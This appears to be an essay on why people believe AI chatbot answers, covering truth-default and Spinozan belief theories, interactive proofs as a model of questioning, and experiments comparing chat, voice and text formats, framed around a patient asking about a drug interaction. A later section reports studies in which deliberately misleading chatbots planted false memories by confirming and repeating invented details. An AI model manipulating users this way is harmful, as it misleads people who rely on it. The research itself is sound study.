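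The students judged interviews they had not conducted, so their scores measure how much the questions revealed but don't measure how asking the questions affects a judge. A patient who can ask anything may ask the unhelpful kind of question, so she might do better with the transcript of a chat in which a pharmacist asked the questions.

A simpler alternative to truth-default theory is that people lean towards belief because they know most of what they hear is true and have nothing better to go on. In that case, telling the patient that an AI gets a third of drug questions wrong should make her more doubtful for the whole chat. If Levine is right, her doubt may fade once a few smooth answers put her back at ease.

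### Understanding as believing

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert placed the problem earlier, at the point where a person understands a claim. He argued, following Spinoza, that people can't understand a claim without first accepting it, and that they can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. He contrasted this with a view he took from Descartes, that people can understand a claim and leave its truth open.

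*On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* (Peters, 2017) describes the experiments that Gilbert's supporters rely on. In the first, people learned statements about an invented language, such as "A monisha is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials they also had to identify a musical tone just after that word appeared, and they tended to remember the false statements from those trials as true. In the second, people read crime reports knowing that true details appeared in black and false ones in red. Some also had to search for digits as they read, and these readers recommended longer prison sentences when the false details made the crime sound worse.

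Conversation could itself distract a judge. Burgoon and colleagues note that people in a conversation have to take turns, keep the topic moving and plan their own words while they follow their partner's. If rejecting a claim takes effort, someone busy composing her next question should accept more false claims. This prediction is about mental strain more than conversation as such, and typed chat may cause less strain than speech because a patient can think for an hour before replying. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies Gilbert's account to online health searches in general, where stress and time pressure may also limit checking.

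Peters objects that Gilbert's experiments show what people do under strain, so they are compatible with a mind that stays neutral until it has too much to do and only then opts for belief. He also describes experiments by Tobias Richter and colleagues that contradict Gilbert more directly. When people already had firm beliefs about a statement, such as "Soft soap is edible", distraction no longer led them to accept it if it was false. In a further test, people saw three words in quick succession and had to say whether the third was spelled correctly. They were faster and more accurate when a correctly spelled word completed a true sentence, or a misspelled one a false sentence. Nobody had asked them to consider whether the sentences were true, so they seem to have rejected the false ones automatically. *More than true or false* reports similar effects with opinions, such as whether the internet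 has made people more isolated.

Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, tested the theory in a preregistered study of 208 people. If the mind marks only falsehoods and stores everything else as true by default, people should remember a "false" label better than a "true" one. The study found no statistically significant difference in either of its two groups. Among people who saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering the label was 62% for true claims and 66% for false ones. Among those who saw mostly false claims, it was 61% and 57%. Nothing distracted the participants, so the result bears on how people store truth and falsity, not on what they do under strain. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated one of Gilbert's experiments with claims about the real world.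 People mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse when the claims were plausible, but less often when they were implausible.

The theory still has support. In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with about a thousand people. Participants saw statements in settings that gave them no reason to believe them, such as a true-or-false quiz. One was "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986". They later rated other statements that the first ones implied or ruled out, such as that the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003. The earlier exposure shifted these ratings too, and familiarity with the wording can't easily explain that. The results are evidence that seeing a claim can change beliefs, but not that understanding a claim always involves believing it.

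The objections to Gilbert are less reassuring in the patient's case. Richter's participants rejected falsehoods easily because they already knew about soap. The patient knows nothing about how an antiviral affects a blood pressure drug, so to her the claim is closer to "A monisha is a star". She may also make the opposite mistake and reject a true answer because it sounds implausible.

### Having to answer objections

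Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a more hopeful account of talk in *Why do humans reason*. They start from the fact that people who reason often distort the evidence and make poor decisions. They suggest that this looks strange only if reasoning exists to help a person think alone. In their argumentative theory, its function is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. A lone thinker collects reasons for what she already believes, and nobody makes her defend them. In a discussion, others look for flaws in her reasons, and she has to answer them or change her mind.

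In one study, students solved a famous logic puzzle far more often in groups than alone. In the puzzle, four cards show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a version of this puzzle in 1998, 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments in this way works. Mercier (2016) complains that cognitive scientists have largely neglected other psychologists' findings on the effects of having to justify an opinion.

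These benefits are less certain in a chat with an AI. Usually the patient asks and the AI answers, so she never has to defend her views. If the AI agrees with her, she gets more reasons for what she already thought, just as she would by reasoning alone. According to the theory, she should benefit more from an AI that asks why she thinks the drugs are safe and then argues against her reasons. She could also ask it for the best case against its own answer.

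The puzzle is also unusually well suited to discussion, because once somebody explains why the 7 matters, the others can see it for themselves. The patient, however, can't see what two drugs do to her blood pressure through argument alone. She can judge whether the AI's reasons are consistent, but she has to take its premises on trust, and an AI with a fluent reply to every objection could win the argument with a false premise.

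### Listeners on guard

Sperber and colleagues use an evolutionary argument to explain why people check both the content of what they hear and its source. People depend on what others tell them, so they are exposed to mistakes and lies. If listeners had no defence, communication would stop benefiting them, so they must have some way of filtering what they hear. Sperber and colleagues call this epistemic vigilance. It need not be conscious, and it doesn't mean general distrust. Someone can walk down a busy street without fearing a collision and still step aside when one is about to happen.

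Sperber and colleagues think that some monitoring runs all the time. This is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's view and fits poorly with Levine's, in which suspicion needs a trigger. Richter's spelling test supports Sperber and colleagues on the monitoring of content, because people noticed false sentences that they had no reason to check. But that monitoring depends on what the listener already knows. Conversation can help by connecting an unfamiliar claim to something familiar. If the patient asks how the drugs interact and learns that Paxlovid slows the body's removal of verapamil, she can relate this to what she knows about taking too large a dose.

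Vigilance may also affect the speaker. Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that people are honest largely because listeners might catch them out. He was replying to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who had questioned how much listeners' vigilance explains the reliability of communication. Even if Sperber is right about people, his argument is weaker when the speaker is a chatbot. A pharmacist who gives dangerous advice may lose customers or her licence, but when a patient catches a chatbot in an error, nothing happens to it in that chat. Developers can use people's ratings to train later versions, but this rewards accuracy only if the raters can recognise it.

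### Questions that a cheat can't foresee

Computer scientists have an exact version of the case for questioning. They imagine a prover who has unlimited computing power but may be lying, and a verifier who can do only a modest amount of calculation. They then ask which of the prover's claims the verifier can check.

Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and holds two cards that look identical to her. The prover says that one is red and the other green. She could not verify this from a written statement, but she can test him.

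1. She shows him both cards, one in each hand, and then hides them behind her back.
2. She secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps the cards, and if it lands tails, she leaves them alone.
3. She shows the cards again and asks whether she swapped them.
4. She repeats this 20 times and rejects his claim if he makes a single mistake.

If the colours differ, the prover can see the difference and is right every time. If they are the same, he has to guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right in each round and a (1/2)²⁰ chance, or 1 in 1,048,576, of being right in all 20. The test works equally well on an honest prover who only imagines a difference, because he too would have to guess. But a third person who reads a transcript of 20 correct answers learns much less than the verifier did, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

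The coin is essential because if the verifier followed a pattern the prover knew, the prover could pass with two identical cards. A prover who can predict every question could write all the answers in advance and hand them over as a document, so the conversation would add nothing.

The comparison with documents uses two classes of problem. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a reasonably short written proof that a limited verifier can check. A completed sudoku is such a proof, because it is easy to check even though it may be hard to find. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A written proof would seem to need an answer to every possible reply, then to every reply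 after that, and it soon becomes too long to read.

IP, for interactive proofs, contains the problems whose "yes" answers a limited verifier can check by asking a prover random questions. She must accept a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 2/3, and a false claim from any prover with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the test makes both errors as rare as she likes. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains NP, the problems whose "yes" answers can be checked by reading a proof of manageable length, and complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger. If they are right, a verifier who can ask questions can check far more than one who can only read such a proof.

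The main trick is to turn one enormous claim into a series of smaller ones. For example, the formula f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy has the values 0, 1, 2 and 6 for the four combinations of 0 and 1, which add up to 9. A cheating prover claims the total is 10.

1. The verifier asks for the total as a formula in x, with only y added up. The true formula is 5x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The cheat needs values that add up to 10, so he sends 6x + 2.
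2. She picks a random x, say 7. His formula gives 44, although the true value is 37. He now has to defend the claim that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 44.
3. She asks for f(7, y) as a formula in y. The truth is 23y + 7, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 37. He sends 30y + 7, whose values add up to 44.
4. She picks a random y, say 5. His formula gives 157. She works out f(7, 5) herself, gets 122 and rejects his claim.

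Each lie forced the prover to tell another, until he told one that the verifier could check. In each round, the true and false formulas are different straight lines, which cross at most once. If she picks a number at random from a million, the chance that the two formulas match there is at most one in a million. She could have added four values herself, but 100 variables give about 10³⁰ values to add up, and she still needs only 100 rounds to check the total.

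Later work by László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Lund, however, implies that a verifier can check at least as much with a fixed proof as by talking, provided that the proof may be astronomically long and she can look up places in it at random. A fixed proof even has an advantage, because its answers are set before she asks anything. Random checking gives the verifier her power with both talk and text.

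### What an ordinary chat lacks

The patient's chat resembles the card test in that she asks questions and something more knowledgeable answers, but it doesn't meet the conditions the theorem requires.

| Condition | Card test | Ordinary chat about two drugs |
|---|---|---|
| The prover can't foresee the questions | A secret coin toss decides each swap | Patients ask similar questions, and the wording often reveals the answer they hope for |
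| The verifier can check the answers | She knows whether she swapped the cards | She can't tell from the answer what the drugs will do |
| The verifier has a rule for rejecting | One mistake ends the test | After a mistake the AI apologises and the chat continues |

The verifier's random questions work because a false claim makes them hard to answer correctly and she can recognise a wrong answer. Unpredictability alone would not be enough, since the patient could ask something no patient has ever asked and the AI could still invent an answer. "Are you sure?" is a poor test by comparison, because it is easy to foresee and both a reliable AI and an unreliable one can answer yes.

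She could come closer to meeting the conditions by asking for a published source for each claim and looking up one or two at random. She would decide beforehand to call the pharmacist instead if a source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. That would give her answers she can check and a rule for rejecting them. AI researchers have tried to build similar conditions into debates in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge.

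Asking the same question in 20 fresh chats would be a much weaker test than it looks, because the figure of 1 in 1,048,576 applies only if a cheat has to guess afresh each time. If a model has learned from its training data that the two drugs are safe together, it may give the same wrong answer in all 20.

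## The same words shown as a chat and as an article

Some researchers show people the same text, either as an article or as a chat, and ask how much they believe it. This isolates the effect of a chat's look and pace, because the wording is the same and nobody can ask questions.

### An encyclopedia page, a typing chatbot and a voice

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people in Britain. Everyone received short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is or how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers on a Wikipedia page, another watched a screen recording of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched a video of Amazon's Alexa speaking them.

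Half of the answers each person received were accurate, and the other half contained two to four errors. Some errors were false facts, but others were contradictions that people could spot without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised anyone who meets a wolf to make loud noises to avoid being noticed. People rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

In both experiments, participants rated accurate answers higher than flawed ones, but the size of this gap depended on the format. This interaction was statistically significant in both the first experiment (F(2, 550) = 9.36, p < .001) and the second (F(2, 659) = 5.89, p = .003), but it was small. Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation in ratings that an effect accounts for, was 0.03 in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second.

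Follow-up tests compared the gap between two formats at a time.

| Formats compared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Static page and voice | p < .001 | p = .008 |
| Typed-out text and voice | p = .02 | p = .665 |
| Static page and typed-out text | p = .212 | p = .029 |

According to the abstract, people detected inaccuracies better in static text than with either kind of conversational agent. Both experiments support this for the voice agent, but only the second supports it for typed-out text. The abstract omits this difference, which matters because most chatbot users read typed-out text.

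The two results for typed-out text don't contradict each other, however. Combining their p-values by Stouffer's method gives about .015. This assumes that discernment was also worse with typed-out text in the first experiment, as the researchers' prediction for the second implies. Between the experiments, they dropped a question about the number of bones in the body because people in both conversational groups had rated the accurate answer slightly below the flawed one. Without that question, a disadvantage for the chat should have been harder to find. So typed-out text probably does reduce discernment somewhat, but the evidence is weaker than it is for voice.

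The flawed answers mixed false facts with contradictions, and people rated whole answers instead of marking mistakes. The ratings therefore can't show whether listeners missed contradictions more often than false facts, as we would expect if readers do better because they can reread. They also can't show whether people who gave low ratings had found an error.

The typed-out answers also differed from the page in more than style, since a chatbot is a different source from an encyclopedia. The recordings differed in pace too, because listeners couldn't set their own as readers could. In the second experiment, half of the participants saw or heard versions without brand names, and the results were the same, so opinions of ChatGPT or Wikipedia in particular can't explain the difference. However, the unbranded page still looked like an encyclopedia.

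### Social presence and ease of processing

To find out why format mattered, Anderl and colleagues asked people afterwards how much social presence they felt, how easy the information was to process, how much they enjoyed it and how much mental effort they made.

The chatbot's typed-out text produced at least as much social presence as the speaker's voice. In the first experiment, social presence averaged 3.72 out of 7 for the typed-out text, 3.41 for the voice and 2.49 for the page, and the second experiment gave similar figures. Ease of processing was nearly the same for the two written formats, at 5.97 and 5.95, but lower for the voice, at 5.61. People who reported more social presence or easier processing also gave higher credibility ratings. A voice may therefore gain some credibility by seeming intelligent and lose some by being harder to follow.

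Controlling for these measures hardly reduced the difference between the page and the two conversational formats. The analysis also predicted how credible people found the answers overall, which is closer to response bias than to discernment, so it doesn't explain why the gap between accurate and flawed answers narrowed. And because nobody varied social presence on its own, believing an answer may make a chatbot seem more intelligent, rather than the other way around.

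The findings on effort are evidence against the idea that people think less in a chat. Reported effort didn't differ significantly between formats in either experiment, and neither did the share of people who admitted looking up facts online during the study. About 7% overall admitted this, and the researchers excluded them from the results. Self-reported effort is a weak measure, though, because someone can work hard at following a voice without checking what it says.

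People also said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they rated the same words as less credible on the encyclopedia page. A patient can be wary of AI in general and still believe a chatbot's answer.

### Health claims in three kinds of screenshot

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, 405 people, mostly women and many of them students, rated four short health texts in Polish for credibility, from 1 to 5. The two true texts said that warm foot baths can help with a fever and that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. The false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need drugs. Each person saw all four as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a discussion forum.

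| Format | People | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 141 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 146 | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 118 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The gap for the ChatGPT conversation was about half as large as for the article. The interaction was stronger than in the experiments with Wikipedia and Alexa, with a partial eta squared of 0.07, and it came from ratings of the false texts. This looks more like a loss of discernment than a general increase in trust, which should have raised ratings of the true texts too. Those ratings were just above the middle of the scale, so they had room to rise. Higham and colleagues have argued that a difference between average ratings is a crude measure of discernment, but the ratings were about equally spread out in all three formats, so people who saw the chat weren't simply using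 a narrower part of the scale.

The main weakness is the small number of texts. Participants judged only two false claims, and the averages combine both. Many readers will find urine therapy absurd, while the claim about blood pressure sounds like something a cautious doctor might say, so a format that makes one claim more believable may not do the same for the other. One of the true texts, on foot baths, is also a doubtful benchmark because the evidence for them is limited. Someone who gave it a low rating for that reason would seem less discerning than she was.

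The screenshots also differed in more than layout. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, while the forum had voting buttons and a username that suggested expertise in health. The ChatGPT conversation had no pictures. The forum was meant to separate the effect of a conversational format from that of an AI source, but the username spoils the comparison, because readers who took the poster for a doctor had good reason to believe the post. Yet the true texts averaged almost the same on the forum (3.20) as in the article (3.17). If the username were the whole explanation, the true texts should have gained as well as the false ones.

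Among people who saw the ChatGPT version, credibility ratings had almost no correlation with how often they used such systems (r = 0.01), so experience with chatbots did not appear to make people more skeptical.

### When all the texts are accurate

An earlier study, *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, July 2023), found no effect of format. Its 606 participants saw screenshots of texts about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, presented as ChatGPT answers, Wikipedia pages or plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three formats. Competence ratings, reading times and mistakes on comprehension questions didn't differ significantly either.

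This result fits the Polish study better than it seems. Huschens and colleagues used texts with no major errors for people to detect, and the Polish study also found no effect of format on true texts. The Huschens results are evidence against a chat layout causing a large general rise in trust, but the experiment couldn't test whether people can tell accurate texts from inaccurate ones. People did rate passages written by ChatGPT as clearer than passages from Wikipedia, so a real chatbot may gain credibility from its writing style. Experiments that use the same words in every format remove that advantage.

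However, accurate text can seem more credible when it unfolds in a chat. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 1,059 people in Germany accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some watched it appear gradually in a chat with typing indicators, and others saw it all at once under headings. The researchers also presented the source as either an AI chatbot or a human scientist.

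The researchers had expected the unfolding chat to seem less objective because it resembled human conversation. People instead rated it as more objective (a standardised effect of 0.19), more trustworthy and more credible. The effect on objectivity didn't differ significantly between the chatbot and the scientist, so it probably doesn't depend on people's ideas about AI. But the study included no false claims, so it could detect only a general rise in trust.

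Greussing and colleagues also tested a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain data sources on 508 other people. It had no significant effect on trustworthiness or credibility. More than half of the participants failed a check of whether they had taken in the disclaimer, but excluding them didn't change the result.

### Text that appears as people watch

The way text appears also affects judgements in real chats. On compar:IA, a website run by the French government, visitors put a prompt to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a model had already answered a visitor's opening prompt, the site chose at random whether to show the old answer almost instantly or have the model write a new one as the visitor watched.

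*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both appear gradually and appear all at once. Excluding ties, the same texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Visitors also called the texts incorrect more often when they appeared all at once.

These people had typed their own prompts, so the effect isn't limited to people watching somebody else's chat. But their votes don't show whether they noticed real errors. It is also unclear whether people trust text more when it unfolds or less when it appears all at once. Chatbots normally write out their answers gradually, so text that appears all at once may look like a stock reply. Unfolding answers that took longer than usual got no more votes, so slowness alone didn't help.

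Ease of reading may be part of the explanation. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025), 297 people judged AI writing tools that displayed text at different speeds. They found 600 words a minute, slightly faster than average reading speed, the most comfortable, and also rated the text highest at that speed. But slow and medium speeds seemed more human than the others, so social presence could have contributed too.

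Chen and colleagues also describe a study by Jin and Gong, in which people accepted AI responses more readily when the text appeared word by word rather than line by line. Word-by-word display had a smaller advantage when people needed to understand the content. If that holds more widely, a patient working out whether she can take two drugs together should be less affected by the display than someone browsing.

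### Missing information

A conversational format can also make people more critical. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) found this in three experiments run between 2017 and 2019, reported in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*. In the first, 1,811 people imagined choosing a restaurant in Los Angeles. Some saw a listing from the review site Yelp, some heard a recorded phone call between a customer and the restaurant, and some got both. When the restaurant's hygiene grade was missing, people who heard only the call were much less willing to eat there than people who saw only the listing, and more likely to remember that the grade was missing. A pause before the refusal to share the grade made them even less willing. The effect was weaker among people who got both the listing and the call.

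Economists argue that such suspicion is reasonable. A restaurant with an A has every reason to show it, so diners should assume that one without a visible grade has a B at best. That gives restaurants with a B a reason to show theirs, and so on, until only restaurants with the worst grade hide it. Research on films that studios don't show to critics before release suggests that people don't reason this far by themselves, but the phone call brought them closer to it.

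But the wording also differed. The listing marked a missing grade with a dash or the words "Not Reported by Owner", while the person on the phone could say "I'm not prepared to share that information", which sounds suspicious in any format. The second experiment replaced the restaurant's host with the Google Assistant, a voice assistant, and included screenshots of a written chat. The chat made people warier of a missing grade than the listing did, and a recording made them warier still. But the wording was again more pointed, because the assistant said the owner had "decided to not report" the grade.

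Only the third experiment used identical words in both formats. In it, 801 people said whether they would hire a dog walker who hadn't enabled customer references on his account. Those who heard this from the Google Assistant were less likely to hire him than those who read it on a screen, and more likely to remember the missing references. But the conversation was spoken and the listing was written, so the difference could come from listening.

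Greater suspicion isn't necessarily better discernment, because a dog walker may have left the feature off for no particular reason. The results for restaurants that did disclose their grades are better evidence of discernment. In the first experiment, people who heard the call were keener on a restaurant with an A, and less keen on one with a C, than people who saw the listing. The conversation made them more sensitive to quality, whereas the chat format in the Polish study made participants less sensitive to truth. The second experiment didn't reproduce the restaurant result, but it compared only grades A and B.

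In all these cases, the listing or the speaker indicated that something was missing. If a chatbot told the patient it had no information on how long the danger to her blood pressure lasts, she might notice and remember this better than a blank line in a leaflet. The experiments don't show that she would notice if the chatbot never mentioned the subject, and Grice's account predicts that people will miss this kind of omission.

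### From watching a chat to taking part

Participants in the experiments on false texts could not ask questions. Anderl and colleagues argue that real interaction should strengthen the effect of a conversational format, partly because social presence may grow as people get used to an AI. This is plausible, but it leaves out what people could do with their questions. Someone who doubts the advice about the wolf while watching a recording can only lower her rating. In a real conversation, she could ask why loud noises would stop the wolf from noticing her, and the chatbot might then correct itself or invent a reason.

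The closest experiments with live chatbots measured memory instead of credibility. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then divided them into five groups. Two groups read either an honest or a misleading summary, two discussed the article with either an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the fifth did neither. Everyone then said which points had appeared in the article. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had significantly more false memories than those who had read the misleading summary.

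The groups had only 36 people each. The study's abstract says that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance. The study also didn't hold the wording constant, and a chatbot can repeat a false point several times in a discussion, while a summary may state it only once. The result is therefore closer to the total effect, which a hospital would want to know, than to the effect of interactivity alone.

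*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) gives an example of this in witness interviews. A chatbot introduced the false detail that the robbers had arrived by car. When the witness accepted it, the chatbot confirmed the detail, repeated it and explained why it mattered. Chatbots that generated their replies, as this one did, produced more false memories than chatbots with a fixed script. This suggests that replies adapted to the person can do harm beyond that of the chat format, although the two kinds of chatbot also said different things.

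Someone can wrongly remember that an article made a claim and still doubt the claim, so false memories are not quite the same as weak scrutiny. According to Hedrih, people who talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their memories than people in the other groups that read a summary or talked to a chatbot. That could prompt them to go back to the article, if they still had it.

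## Listening to an AI compared with reading it

Someone who listens to an AI often has no text to go back to. In the experiments with Wikipedia and Alexa, listeners did worse than readers at telling accurate answers from flawed ones. The cause could have been the lack of a text to reread, the fixed pace or the appeal of a voice. Older research on recorded speeches, political videos and lies can help separate these causes, and covers far more people than trials of voice assistants do.

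### Difficult messages

By the 1970s, psychologists had noticed that people generally understood written messages better than spoken ones, yet reviewers of the research held that spoken messages changed more minds. In 1976, Rochelle Chaiken and Alice Eagly argued that which form persuades more depends on how difficult the message is. Chaiken's 1975 master's thesis, *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, which Eagly supervised, describes an experiment on this question in detail.

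In the study, 252 students considered a dispute over a company that hadn't paid its workers a Christmas bonus. After some background reading, they read, heard on audio tape or watched on video a law student's argument that the company owed the workers nothing. The argument had an easy version, with about 20 words per sentence, and a difficult version, which made the same points in sentences of about 30 words with rarer vocabulary, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase". Readers had seven minutes, about as long as the recordings lasted.

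The table shows how many points opinions moved towards the company on a 15-point scale, compared with 47 students who saw only the background.

| Version | Written | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

The difficult version had half as much effect on listeners as on readers. Students understood the easy version about equally well in every format, but understood the difficult one less well when they heard or watched it. In the textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, Stiff and Mongeau (2016) attribute this to readers being able to go back over a sentence they didn't follow.

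So listening to something difficult made people harder to persuade, the opposite of what critics of voice assistants might fear. The number of objections that students wrote down didn't differ significantly between formats either. But Chaiken didn't vary the quality of the arguments, and a listener who can't follow an argument can't find the flaw in it. The explanation of how an antiviral slows the body's removal of verapamil is difficult, and a patient who hears it once may miss a mistake or dismiss a true warning.

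Comprehension may not explain the whole pattern in the table. The pattern weakened but remained statistically significant when Chaiken adjusted for how much the students remembered and how pleasant they had found the experience. She suspected that recordings also make people more willing to yield to a speaker, though she found little direct evidence of this. Her memory test had only three arguments to recall and eleven questions to answer, so the adjustment could easily have missed part of the effect of comprehension.

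Corston and Colman (2008), in *Modality of Communication and Recall of Health-Related Information*, gave 108 students the same health warning in print, on audio tape or as a video of someone talking. Students recalled more from print and audio than from video, so the image seems to have reduced recall in that study. Stiff and Mongeau also describe a 2009 study of news, in which people with advanced degrees remembered more from written reports and people with no more than a high school education remembered more from television. Most experiments on format use students, who read a lot, so the results may overstate how much the average patient loses by listening.

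### Likeable speakers

In 1983, Chaiken and Eagly found that a likeable speaker was more persuasive on video than in print, while an unlikeable speaker was less so. Accounts of the experiment disagree about audio alone, the case that matters for most voice assistants. Skalski and Tamborini (2005), in *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion*, report that audio had a similar effect to video, while Stiff and Mongeau report that its effect was similar to that of print.

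Skalski and Tamborini's version fits better with *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, an experiment in which female students either heard or read an advertisement for a mobile phone. The speaker's likeability had more influence on those who heard it, while the speaker's expertise had more influence on those who read it. This is a disadvantage for anyone listening to medical advice, because a speaker's expertise is some evidence that the advice is right and likeability is not.

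A speaker's likeability can also affect how people judge his arguments. Skalski and Tamborini had 152 students read or watch the same speech, in which a university administrator argued for switching to trimesters. Beforehand, the students read an interview in which he either praised their university or criticised it. Students who felt that he was in the room with them had more favourable thoughts about his arguments if they had read the friendly interview, and fewer if they had read the unfriendly one. The researchers didn't vary this feeling of presence directly, so liking his arguments may have made students feel that he was present.

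Video could also work against him. Among students who had read the friendly interview, ratings of how pleasing he was fell from 9.85 out of 15 in print to 7.47 on a 50-inch screen. One student wrote, "The bags under his eyes bugged me". A synthetic voice has no such drawbacks, and its developer can pick whichever voice users like best. If likeability counts for more in speech, it will usually make listeners more likely to accept what an AI says, whether or not it is true.

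### Political videos and their transcripts

The largest comparison of formats suggests that video is only slightly more persuasive than text, if at all. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips, mostly political advertisements and popular videos about COVID-19. For each clip, a participant watched the video, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or saw neither.

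The researchers asked people whether they believed the event in the clip had happened, for instance that Senator Bernie Sanders had said public college should be free. They also asked whether people agreed with the message. Compared with the transcript, video raised belief in the event by 0.26 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.28 in the other, but raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the median opinion to about the 54th percentile.

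Footage is evidence of what someone said, so it makes sense to believe more readily that Sanders said something after watching him say it. An AI's voice shows only that the system produced the sentence, which the patient already knew, and not whether her two drugs are safe together. The smaller effect, on agreement, is therefore the better guide to what a voice might add.

The study is still a rough guide, because its clips combined voices with pictures and it didn't test whether people could tell true messages from false ones. Wittenberg and colleagues also think they probably overestimated the advantage of video, since a transcript is clumsy writing and a proper article might persuade more. Any comparison of an AI's spoken answer with its transcript has the same problem, because an answer that works well aloud may read badly. Some written formats, such as tables, can hardly be spoken at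 all.

### Hearing a liar

Research on lie detection gives little support to many people's feeling that they can judge someone better by hearing them than by reading their words. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. In the fifty studies that compared media directly, accuracy didn't differ significantly between transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound, but people did worse with silent video than with any of these.

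Averages across all the studies, including those that used only one medium, show a difference in trust as well. They don't include transcripts.

| Medium | Statements judged true | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Video with sound | 56.3% | 54.0% |

People could barely tell lies from truths in any medium, but they called statements true more often when they could hear the speaker. In the few studies that directly compared videos with sound to transcripts, people judged the videos more truthful by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference between sound alone and transcripts was not significant. Hearing a person may therefore make people more likely to believe what is said, without making them better at telling lies from truths.

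*I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) also found that format made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether accounts were true, or to how credible they found them. In the experiment, 246 people watched, listened to or read eight accounts of bad experiences, such as accidents and crimes, half of them invented. The researchers had predicted that people who watched a video would do worse than those who only listened or read, because seeing the speaker would distract them from what he said.

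These results don't apply directly to an AI's mistakes. The judges could hardly check whether a stranger had really been in an accident, whereas a patient can look up a drug interaction that an AI mentions. The judges' accuracy was also so close to chance that changing the format could have done little to lower it.

The case for listening is even weaker with an AI. Bogaard and colleagues cite a review of 158 possible signs of lying, which found that almost three quarters were unrelated to lying and most of the rest were only weakly related. Software that turns finished text into speech doesn't supply even the weak signs, since it can pronounce a wrong dose as smoothly as a right one. A confident tone can still impress people. For Chaiken's study, an amateur actor recorded the law student's argument in a confident and a hesitant tone, and students who got the confident version thought the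 speaker more expert. Their opinions moved 3.78 points, compared with 3.16 for the hesitant version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Talking to an AI instead of typing

Whether people speak or type to an AI can also change what they say. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between 203 business students and an AI that always took the opposing side. One question was what Netflix should prioritise in its content strategy. The students spoke in 458 of the debates and typed in 499.

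When they spoke, the students used about 263 more words per debate and repeated themselves more, much as Ong would have predicted. They also covered a wider range of ideas. In one typed debate, a student made three arguments in the first message and then spent the rest of the debate refining them. A student who argued the same position aloud used twice as many words and moved on to new proposals, such as making content with AI and testing new features on customers.

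Much of the extra range came from talking for longer. Speech had a 1.4-point advantage on the researchers' measure of range. After they adjusted for the number of words, the advantage fell to 0.18 points but was still statistically significant.

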